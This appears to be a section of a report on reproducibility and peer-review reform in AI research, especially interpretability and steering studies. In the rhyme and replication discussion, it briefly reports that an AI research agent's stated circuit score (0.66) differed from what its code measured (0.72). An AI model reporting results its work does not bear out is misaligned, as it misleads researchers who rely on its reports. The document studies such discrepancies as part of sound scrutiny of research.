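Reading code takes far fewer resources than running it. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* (Iversen, Nasri and colleagues) used an AI agent to compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. The agent could retrieve code for 87 of them and reported 609 discrepancies, usually because code was missing or did something other than what the paper described. Only eight papers had code that the agent could find for every result it traced. Eleven machine-learning researchers checked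 120 of the discrepancies and judged 1.7% to be incorrect.

*ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collected the GitHub "issues", or problems reported by users, for the code of 1,149 recent conference papers, and used a language model to keep the ones about reproducibility. The researchers then gave four AI agents each paper and its code, without letting them run anything, and compared the problems the agents listed with those users had reported.

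The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, raised at least one problem related to a user's complaint for about 90% of the papers. This figure is not the share of papers that are irreproducible or the share of problems the agent found. An agent that lists many possible faults has many chances to match a complaint, and the match only has to concern a related problem. The agents often identified the right part of the code but were worse at finding the exact fault.

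GitHub issues are nonetheless a useful record, because they come from people who needed the code to work. They only cover papers that people tried to use, so a repository with no complaints may be one that nobody has opened. Most issues are also about problems running the code. A user of the honesty paper's code would report a missing file, but would have no reason to open an issue about whether the vector represents honesty or caution.

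### The estimate that reproducibility has doubled

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) estimates that the share of reproducible empirical AI papers rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. The study based this estimate on the materials shared with each paper and success rates from an earlier study, without rerunning any experiments.

| | 2014 | 2024 | Assumed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
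| Open code and data | 11% | 64% | 86% |
| Open data only | 57% | 27% | 33% |
| Private data | 32% | 9% | None available |
| Estimated reproducible | 28% | 64% | |

The middle row is what remains after subtracting the other two groups. The published estimates follow if papers with private data count as failures:

2014: 0.11 × 86% + 0.57 × 33% = 28%

2024: 0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% = 64%

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues tried to reproduce 30 highly cited AI studies but dropped eight because they could not get the data or hardware. They at least partly reproduced six of the seven papers that shared code and data, and five of the 15 that shared only data. With so few papers, the 95% intervals for these success rates are wide, running from about 42% to nearly 100% for papers with code and data, and from about 12% to 62% for papers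 with only data.

The calculation uses the same two rates for every year, so the whole increase comes from authors sharing more. This improvement gives outsiders a better chance of finding mistakes. But the 64% is a poor guide to what would happen if somebody tried to rerun a typical paper from 2024, and it doesn't measure whether the papers' explanations are right.

### Reproductions of interpretability research

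Abid's totals cover all of ICML and do not separate out interpretability or steering. A keyword search could return unrelated work, such as Hugging Face's entry on ProConMV, an "interpretable" system for diagnosing diabetic eye disease that has little to do with explaining language models.

The field has a larger presence in the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, an annual event for studies that test published work, which became a NeurIPS track in 2026. The challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists 16 papers, all of which TMLR had already accepted. Four of them re-examine interpretability research. Two concern CLIP, a model that connects images with text. The other two, by separate teams, examine the same paper on bilinear layers, and one of them won an award.

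In that original paper, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, proposed a way to explain part of a network from its weights alone, without collecting activations. A bilinear layer multiplies two linear functions of its input **x**. Any single output of the layer can therefore be written as a sum of squares:

output = λ₁(**v**₁ · **x**)² + λ₂(**v**₂ · **x**)² + …

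Each **v** is a direction in the input, and each λ gives its importance. If a few values of λ are much larger than the rest, a researcher needs to look at only a few directions. Pearce and colleagues reported this pattern in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models, and concluded that these layers could replace the usual ones.

Anyone with the weights can recalculate the λs and will get the same numbers. Whether a direction looks like a meaningful concept is partly a matter of opinion, and testing whether the layers can replace ordinary ones in general requires training other models. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) addresses a different question, what determines whether a language model outputs a fact it has learned or a contradictory statement from the prompt. It set out to verify the original findings and then test how robust they were by varying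 the setup.

Acceptance in this challenge does not mean the original paper held up. Another of its 2026 awards went to *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, a critical analysis of a popular text-generation method.

Even AI agents have trouble rerunning interpretability code. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) used agents to check mechanistic interpretability research by executing its code, and many runs failed because of missing packages or activations with the wrong dimensions. In one project that ran, an AI research agent had traced how a model predicts several words in a row to a circuit, a small set of components, and reported a score of 0.66. The checking agent found an overlapping circuit but measured 0.72 in all three runs. Even though the new score was higher, the consistent difference suggests that the report and the code measured different things.

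*Mechanist* (2026) gives AI systems a claim from each of 16 recent interpretability papers but withholds the paper and its code repository, so the systems have to design their own experiments. If the claim is that one thing inside a model causes another, graders check whether the system intervened on the model or only measured a correlation.

### The same effect with a different explanation

A study of rhyming poems shows that a steering effect can reappear without the mechanism that was supposed to explain it. In 2025 Anthropic reported on its own website that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", the model ended the next line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and another candidate, "habit", were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features and added one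 for "green", the ending changed, but only if they intervened at the line break.

Outsiders cannot rerun this experiment because the model and the tool used to find its features are private. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tries the same kind of intervention on four small open models, using public transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders. It splits Anthropic's result into three claims: steering works at only one position, that position is the line break, and the model stores a plan for the rhyme there.

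Jacopin tested seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. In all seven, steering worked at exactly one position, so a graph of the results had a single spike, as Anthropic's did. But the spike was in a different place from Anthropic's, at the end of the prompt or, in one case, just before the end, where the model was about to write the rhyming word. A model that improvises would respond there too, because adding a word's feature immediately before the model chooses the rhyme makes that word more likely. Even so, only two of the seven combinations raised the new word's probability enough to affect the text, to 48% and 85%.

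A reviewer of an earlier version suspected that any feature might have most of its effect at that last position, and asked for a control to distinguish the effect of the position from that of the particular features. Jacopin repeated the test with random features and found that the reviewer was largely right about the position. In the two strongest cases, though, the real features had at least hundreds of times more effect than the random ones.

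Steering at the line break had no effect on the rhyme. When the models wrote a whole line themselves, the added word usually came first (in 703 of 720 lines in one set of runs), and the rhyme six words later stayed the same. Jacopin then replaced all the model's activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

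Jacopin acknowledges that none of this refutes Anthropic's result. The open models were at least a hundred times smaller by Jacopin's estimate, and the study selected features that promote a rhyming word, so it could have missed a plan stored in another form. Jacopin also cites work by Hanna and Ameisen, who found rhyme planning in open models and argue that it emerges as models grow. But someone who had checked only for a single spike would have reported that they had reproduced planning.

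Rerunning the honesty paper's code would carry the same risk. It would produce the same fall in false answers, which would be good evidence against a typing error or an invented table. But either honesty or caution could still explain the fall. If an agent reran every experiment in the paper, an automated judge might mark the claim about the mechanism as verified along with the rest.

To test the mechanism, the agent would have had to design an experiment the authors never ran, such as one with questions the model answers falsely only when it has a reason to lie. Under the ICML challenge's rules, a full verdict from that experiment would have earned two points, the same as rerunning the authors' script.

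## Replication tracks, critique tracks and changes to reviewing

A logbook on a website was enough for participants in the ICML challenge, but researchers who spend months on a careful replication usually want a publication. Main conferences tend to favour new methods, though NeurIPS now has a track for replications. Other researchers want conferences to publish critiques as well, or to change how reviewers work so that fewer papers need correcting.

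### The reproducibility track at NeurIPS

Joelle Pineau started the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge at ICLR in 2018. In the early years, participants picked a paper, tried to reproduce it and reported the results. Teachers liked the format, and the University of Amsterdam built a course around it. The organisers came to think that a paper is never simply reproducible or not, and began to favour studies that tested particular claims in new settings.

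They also tried to make the work count for more in a researcher's career. *ReScience*, a journal for reproductions, published the early reports, and TMLR took over in 2023. Participants presented posters at NeurIPS in 2022 and 2023, and the challenge held its first conference in person at Princeton in 2025. It became an official NeurIPS track in 2026.

Under NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, a study must first pass TMLR's ordinary review, and TMLR must certify it as reproducibility work. The challenge's committee then does a "light compatibility review" to check that the paper fits the track and to decide whether it gets a talk or a poster. The paper remains a TMLR publication, and NeurIPS only presents it. TMLR suits replications because it does not require novelty, so a study that only confirms an earlier result can be accepted. The organisers say they value failed reproductions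 as much as successful ones.

TMLR interprets reproducibility broadly. In one week of May 2026, it certified both a conventional reproduction of a reinforcement-learning method and a study of what makes planning with a certain kind of world model succeed (TMLR, 2026).

Sixteen papers were accepted for 2026, compared with about 5,300 in the main NeurIPS programme a year earlier. Four are the interpretability studies described above, but none of the 16 appears to be about steering a language model. The call covers claims published at leading venues since 2025, which, read strictly, excludes contrastive activation addition, which dates from 2024.

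Some related work reaches NeurIPS through its separate Journal Track. NeurIPS (2026) lists 88 papers in that track, 64 of them from TMLR, including one on how the choice of inputs and measurements affects the circuits researchers find. Authors cannot present the same paper in both tracks.

It is too early to say whether the new track will lead to more replications. Its first papers will appear in Sydney in December 2026, and work on many of them began before NeurIPS announced the track.

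### The case for a critique track

In their proposal for a "Refutations and Critiques" track, Schaeffer and colleagues collected disputes about prominent papers. One of these papers, which won an ICML award in 2022, claimed that training on condensed data protects privacy. Critics found that the method was no more private than a naive baseline and that its proof relied on an assumption stronger than its conclusion.

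Another dispute concerns an equation from a 2020 OpenAI paper about best-of-*n* sampling, in which a model writes *n* answers and a program keeps the one with the highest rating. The equation gives the KL divergence, a measure of how far this procedure moves the model from its normal behaviour:

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

Later researchers showed that the right-hand side of the equation is only an upper bound on the divergence. For example, if a model always writes the same answer, its best answer out of four is the same as any other, so the true divergence is zero, but the equation gives 0.64. Schaeffer and colleagues know of nobody who has checked whether the correction changes the results of the studies that used the equation.

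The case closest to interpretability involves networks trained to track their own position. A *Nature* paper and two NeurIPS spotlights reported that these networks naturally develop representations like those in mammalian brains. Schaeffer and other critics found that the representations came from the researchers' design choices rather than from the task.

These cases illustrate the problem but cannot show how common it is. In three of the proposal's five main examples, the critics included an author of the proposal.

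The proposal acknowledges that its account of what happens to criticism is also mostly anecdotal, but the account fits what happened to several steering claims. One researcher found that a new training method had beaten a standard one only because the standard one had been badly tuned. The researcher described this on Twitter but never wrote it up, believing that the field would not value a publication about it. A critique in the journal *Distill* of a well-known paper on adversarial examples has 2% as many citations as the original. Schaeffer posted a public comment on an ICLR 2025 submission, arguing that it left out contrary evidence. The area chair recommended rejection, but the paper was accepted as a spotlight.

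Most conferences have no way to attach a correction to a paper, and they cannot make authors withdraw one. Schaeffer and colleagues propose that conferences link each accepted critique to the paper it criticises. That would help a reader who finds the honesty paper but has no reason to search for later work on refusals.

#### What reviewers would look for

A critique would have to be rigorous, address something central to the original paper, and help improve later research. Reviewers would also consider how influential the original was and how much the critique changes what the field believes. The original authors would get a chance to respond, and the conference might drop anonymity if the evidence includes public exchanges that identify the people involved.

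The track would cover critiques of how results are interpreted, as well as failed reproductions. For example, a critic of the honesty paper could accept that false answers fell but show that refusals account for most of the drop.

Judging critiques by how influential the target paper is makes sense when space is limited, but obscure papers would still get little scrutiny. A developer might rely on one of those papers because it happens to cover the model they are using.

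#### Objections

Schaeffer and colleagues argue for a separate critique track because critiques have a harder time in review. They say many reviewers don't care about the earlier paper and a few have connections to its authors. Main conferences do accept some critiques, such as Tan's study of unreliable steering vectors and Hase's challenge to the tracing of facts, both published at NeurIPS. These acceptances don't show whether a separate track is needed, since nobody knows how many sound critiques reviewers rejected or researchers never wrote.

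A critique track could also attract personal attacks and complaints about trivial mistakes. The proposed criteria would exclude both if reviewers enforced them, and a published reply would let readers hear the other side. Young researchers may still be reluctant to criticise a famous laboratory under their own names.

Critics make mistakes too. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a refutation of a method for making image classifiers robust. The critics later found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. Disputes can also continue for several rounds. In AxBench, sparse autoencoders performed poorly at steering two Gemma models, and in 2026 Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal. A track that accepted the first critique but had no place for the rebuttal would give readers an incomplete account of the dispute.

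A more practical difficulty is that a new track would add work for reviewers. The proposal cites the shortage of qualified reviewers as a reason to expect little from reforming ordinary review, but the new track would need some of the same people. Judging a critique can take longer than judging a normal paper, because the reviewer has to understand both the critique and the paper it criticizes. Still, there would be far fewer critiques than new papers, and one good critique of a popular method could keep many groups from building on it.

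A critique track's prestige may matter most to the people who would write critiques. NeurIPS created a track for datasets and benchmarks partly because researchers had too little incentive to publish such work, and Schaeffer and colleagues hope a critique track would similarly encourage critiques. Their argument depends on NeurIPS treating the track as equal to its main programme.

No major conference appears to have adopted the proposal, although NeurIPS published it in its 2025 position paper track. Schaeffer's group wrote the critique *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* as a sample submission to the proposed track, and it later won an award in the reproducibility challenge. The challenge is evidently broad enough for some critiques of a paper's conclusions, which weakens the case for a second track, but it does not attach those critiques to the papers they criticise.

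### Reviewing that continues after publication

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose a less formal option for their own field, a website where anyone can post replications, negative results, small experiments and comments on published papers, and where authors can respond at any time. Over time, the field would turn the most useful lessons into written guidelines. The site would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so readers could find later claims affected by a mistake in an earlier one.

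Their main example is a disagreement about how small networks learn group multiplication, a more general form of the clock arithmetic described at the start. Two peer-reviewed papers gave contradictory explanations. A third later found that both were partly right and that their different methods had made them hard to compare. Reviewers who saw only one of the first two papers could hardly have reached that conclusion.

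Interpretability researchers already have many such discussions on LessWrong, Discord and Twitter, but outsiders struggle to find them and the posts can disappear. A shared site would help with both problems, but Lan and colleagues concede that it would be much less useful if people stopped contributing after the initial enthusiasm. Nobody has yet tested whether such a site catches more false claims than the existing forums do.

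### Making reviewers' judgments less noisy

#### Checklists learned from past reviews

Liu and colleagues designed a checklist to make different reviewers consider the same issues. They kept the claims from old reviews that a reader could check against the reviewed paper. Software then grouped similar claims under general questions, such as whether the baselines are adequate. For each new paper, a model answers the questions before the reviewers see them.

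A checklist can be too specific or too vague. Hardly any two reviewers will have asked whether a paper reports results on one particular dataset, whereas nearly every review contains some complaint about the experiments. Liu and colleagues chose the level of detail that maximised:

agreement between reviews of the same paper − agreement between reviews of different papers

When criticisms were matched using a set of 100 questions, 16.2% of a NeurIPS reviewer's checkable criticisms raised the same question as another review of that paper, compared with 6.1% for reviews of different papers. This gap of about 10.1 percentage points was larger than the gap with 50 questions (9.8) or 2,000 (4.2). A set of 100 questions also worked best for ICLR.

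The researchers tested the checklists mostly on simulated reviewers. For 30 papers from each conference, they had nearly 50 copies of a language model review each paper, each with a different set of concerns, and took the average score as the target. They then measured how far small committees fell from it:

error = variance between committees + bias²

Bias here is how far the checklist moves the average score away from the target. For a committee of three, the checklist reduced the error by 58% on the NeurIPS papers and 21% on the ICLR papers. With four reviewers, it had essentially no benefit on the ICLR papers, where the error was 0.21 with or without it. Adding reviewers kept reducing the variance but did not change the bias.

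Much of the improvement does not depend on the learning procedure. The NeurIPS 2021 checklist cut a single simulated reviewer's error from 0.82 to 0.25, and the learned checklist cut it to 0.21.

In a small test, twenty people ranked two sets of three NeurIPS papers, one set with a completed checklist and one without. They put 48% of the pairs in the wrong order without the checklist, about what guessing would produce, and 22% with it. The difference is large, but it comes from six papers that the researchers picked because their scores clearly differed. The "right" order was also NeurIPS's own, and the checklist came from NeurIPS reviews, so participants may have learned from it what NeurIPS reviewers like.

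Both tests measure reliability rather than validity. Suppose most reviewers without a checklist would overlook the missing refusal counts and give the honesty paper a 5. If a checklist led every reviewer to notice the omission and give the paper a 3, the formula would count the change as bias, even though the reviewers had become more accurate. Testing whether checklists help reviewers catch false claims would require a trial with planted errors.

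#### Acceptance rates by research area

Xu and colleagues found that a paper's topic helps predict whether it is accepted, even when its score is known. They called on conferences to publish acceptance rates by area for papers with similar scores. They also want explicit criteria for each area. If ICLR's area chairs require higher scores from interpretability papers because reviewers in that area are generous, they could state that reason and others could check it.

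This would take little effort, but conferences would need to publish the margins of error too. Xu and colleagues compared the overall acceptance rate of each of 146 topics with the average. At the usual 5% threshold, 59 topics differed from the average, but only 19 did after the strictest correction for multiple comparisons. Ranking areas without that correction would make a good deal of chance variation look like favouritism.

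Outsiders can already calculate these rates for ICLR. Xu and colleagues tried to do so for NeurIPS 2024 but gave up because the public sample was too selective. NeurIPS and ICML organisers have the complete data and could publish the rates without revealing any individual rejection. Publishing them would expose uneven standards between areas, but it would not show which interpretability papers are wrong.

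### Reducing the load

#### Limits on submissions

For its 2027 conference, ICLR limited each person to 20 submissions. Only one of these could be a paper with no author qualified to review for the conference. TMLR also limits submissions.

ICLR based the second rule on its 2026 data. About 20% of that year's submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors. The organisers desk-rejected a quarter of these, and the rest had about half the acceptance rate of papers whose authors were on the programme committee. Some were excellent, so ICLR allowed one such paper rather than none.

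The rules could have removed only a small part of the 2026 load. About 40% of the papers without a qualified author, or 8% of all submissions, came from people who had submitted more than one, and the rules would still have allowed each of those people one. Fewer than 0.2% of authors had submitted more than 20 papers. Even with the limits, ICLR had more than twice as many papers to review in 2027 as in 2026, though the total might have been higher without them.

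They also disadvantage newcomers, who write much of the interpretability research. A student with two sound steering papers and no experienced co-author has to hold one back. ICLR acknowledges that such a student may be tempted to add a qualified researcher who did none of the work, and has asked people to report these arrangements.

Arbuzov and colleagues point out that limits change how many papers a conference receives and who reviews them, but not how it reaches a decision. In their simulations, even the much smaller conference of 2023 accepted many of the wrong papers.

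#### Names on rejected papers

ICLR now defends its policy of revealing who wrote rejected papers as a way to discourage careless submissions. It argues that people who ask others to spend hours on a paper should be willing to put their names to it.

The threat of embarrassment seems to deter some authors, but it may deter cautious people more than careless ones, and ICLR's submissions doubled while the policy was in force. Publishing reviews also lets a reader who knows that a steering paper was rejected look up the reviewers' objections.

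#### Staged review

Conferences could also spend less time on weak papers and more on the leading candidates. AAAI, another large AI conference, already reviews in two stages. Arbuzov and colleagues propose a longer sequence:

1. Software checks each paper's format and basic soundness.
2. Authors who submitted papers rank short summaries of other people's, so that each paper gets 20 independent judgments.
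3. The leading papers receive full reviews.

They estimate that this would take 87 working years for the ICLR 2027 submissions, compared with 188 for the conference's actual first round of reviews. The estimate includes the time authors would spend on the summaries.

Averaging 20 judgments can also reduce noise a lot. If each judgment were as noisy as a full ICLR 2027 review, the averages from two separate groups of 20 would correlate at 1/(1 + 4.21/20), or 0.83, compared with 0.42 for two groups of three reviewers.

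The danger for interpretability is that all the readers would see the same short summary. "We found the honesty direction" looks better in a summary than "we reduced false answers in one model", and averaging 20 judgments does not correct a mistake that every reader makes. The simulations the proposal rests on cannot reveal this problem because they treat quality as whatever the readers agree on. A conference could test for it by fully reviewing a random sample of the papers eliminated early.

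### Catching more errors before acceptance

#### AI feedback for reviewers and authors

In its 2025 trial, ICLR randomly chose about half of roughly 45,000 reviews to receive AI feedback. The system gave feedback on 18,946 reviews, suggesting ways to make them clearer, more specific and more useful to authors. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions. Those who revised their reviews used 12,222 suggestions, or between two and three per revised review.

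In a blind comparison, machine-learning researchers judged the revised review better than the original 89% of the time. Authors' replies were 48 words longer on average when the system had selected the review for feedback. Because the selection was random, this is good evidence that the feedback affected the discussion. The feedback had no significant effect on which papers ICLR accepted.

The trial cannot show whether reviewers noticed more errors, because ICLR did not plant any in the papers. The most likely benefit of giving reviewers feedback on their reviews is that it makes vague objections specific enough to act on. For example, a reviewer who had written "the evaluation is unconvincing" might have explained that refusals could account for the result. If the reviewer had not thought of refusals, the feedback would probably have made the review clearer without adding that objection.

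Conferences have also begun to offer authors AI checks before submission. ICLR has made Google's Paper Assistant Tool available, citing positive feedback from ICML, NeurIPS and the theoretical computer science conference STOC. Such feedback is weak evidence that the tool finds serious errors, but tests of similar systems suggest it should catch many wrong numbers and fewer omissions. Checking before submission makes sense because authors know their experiments and can quickly dismiss false alarms, and they can run missing controls before anyone judges the paper.

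#### Stating the assumptions behind a mechanism

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) propose that authors be required to state whether they make a causal claim, how their experiments support it and what those experiments assume. Authors would then test at least one of the assumptions and explain what would follow if it were false.

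The honesty paper assumes that its pairs of prompts differ in honesty and in nothing else that affects false answers. If the paper stated this assumption, a reviewer could easily ask whether the prompts also differ in caution, and the researchers might even think of that themselves.

Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on such assumptions. Many treated an explanation's good score on some test as evidence of cause and effect. A second audit, in which two people coded 30 papers, found a similar pattern, though the exact counts depended on the coding rules. The first ten papers were not a random sample, and authors may discuss assumptions without giving them a section. The proposal is still attractive because it requires only a page of text, but authors could soon learn to fill that page with assumptions nobody doubts.

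#### Replication as part of review

A more ambitious idea is to test a paper's claims before accepting it. The AI agents in *The Story is Not the Science* run a project's code, try to rebuild the experiment from the written plan, and test whether the findings generalise. New results must fall within 5% of the original, so the circuit with a reported score of 0.66 and a measured score of 0.72 would fail.

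The code check at STAI-X was a limited version of this, and it probably worked as well as it did because the authors still needed something from the conference.

Cost is the main argument against doing the same at ICLR. SAI typically spent $8,900 on fully reproducing an ICML talk. At that rate, reproducing the 5,355 papers accepted for ICLR 2026 would cost about $48 million, and a few very expensive papers could push the total much higher. Failed runs would create more work, since somebody has to decide whether the paper or the agent was at fault. Authors who use private models or data might be unable to take part, and a strict rule would exclude some of the most important interpretability research.

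Steering is one of the better areas in which to try replication during peer review, because many steering papers use small open models and a new vector takes little computing to build. A conference could require replication only for papers it is about to accept, and for just one claim the authors name in advance. The person or agent doing the check would also need permission to add an experiment the authors never ran.

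### Which reforms would help with a weak baseline

Suppose the honesty paper had the weak baseline described earlier, comparing a vector tuned over 40 settings with only one instruction, "Be honest". The table shows what each reform could have done about this.

| Reform | Main fault it addresses | Status, December 2026 | Effect on the weak baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility track | Lack of correction | In force at NeurIPS | Could expose it after publication |
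| Critique track | Lack of correction | Proposal | Could expose it after publication |
| Continuous reviewing | Lack of correction | Proposal | Could expose it once a preprint is out |
| Learned checklist | Noise | Tested in simulation and on 20 people | Would prompt reviewers to consider it |
| Acceptance rates by area | Noise | Proposal | None |
| Submission limits | Overload | In force at ICLR and TMLR | Slight, if reviewers get more time |
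| Names on rejected papers | Overload | In force at ICLR | Slight, if authors take more care |
| Staged review | Overload and noise | In force at AAAI; longer version simulated | Might hide it in the early stages |
| AI feedback on reviews | Missed errors | Tested in a randomised trial | Would sharpen an objection already made |
| AI checks for authors | Missed errors | In use at several conferences | Might flag it before submission |
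| Stated assumptions | Missed errors | Proposal | Little; more useful for the mechanism |
| Replication during review | Missed errors | In use at STAI-X, for code | Would expose it only with a new baseline |

The checklist looks most useful here, because reviewers can see a weak baseline in the paper if they think to look. Liu and colleagues also found that a language model using the 100-question checklist identified 30 of 32 points that human reviewers had raised about a set of papers. But the questions are general, so a model could answer that the honesty paper includes a baseline, and a reviewer new to steering might accept that.

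A question written by specialists, such as whether the authors tuned the prompt as thoroughly as the vector, would be harder to satisfy. The authors could then run the comparison during the rebuttal, since trying 40 instructions on 500 questions takes little computing. But even specialists' guidelines can omit this question. In their table of common pitfalls, Lan and colleagues advise anyone auditing a steering paper to check that it uses diverse benchmarks, and the honesty paper could pass that check without including a better prompt.
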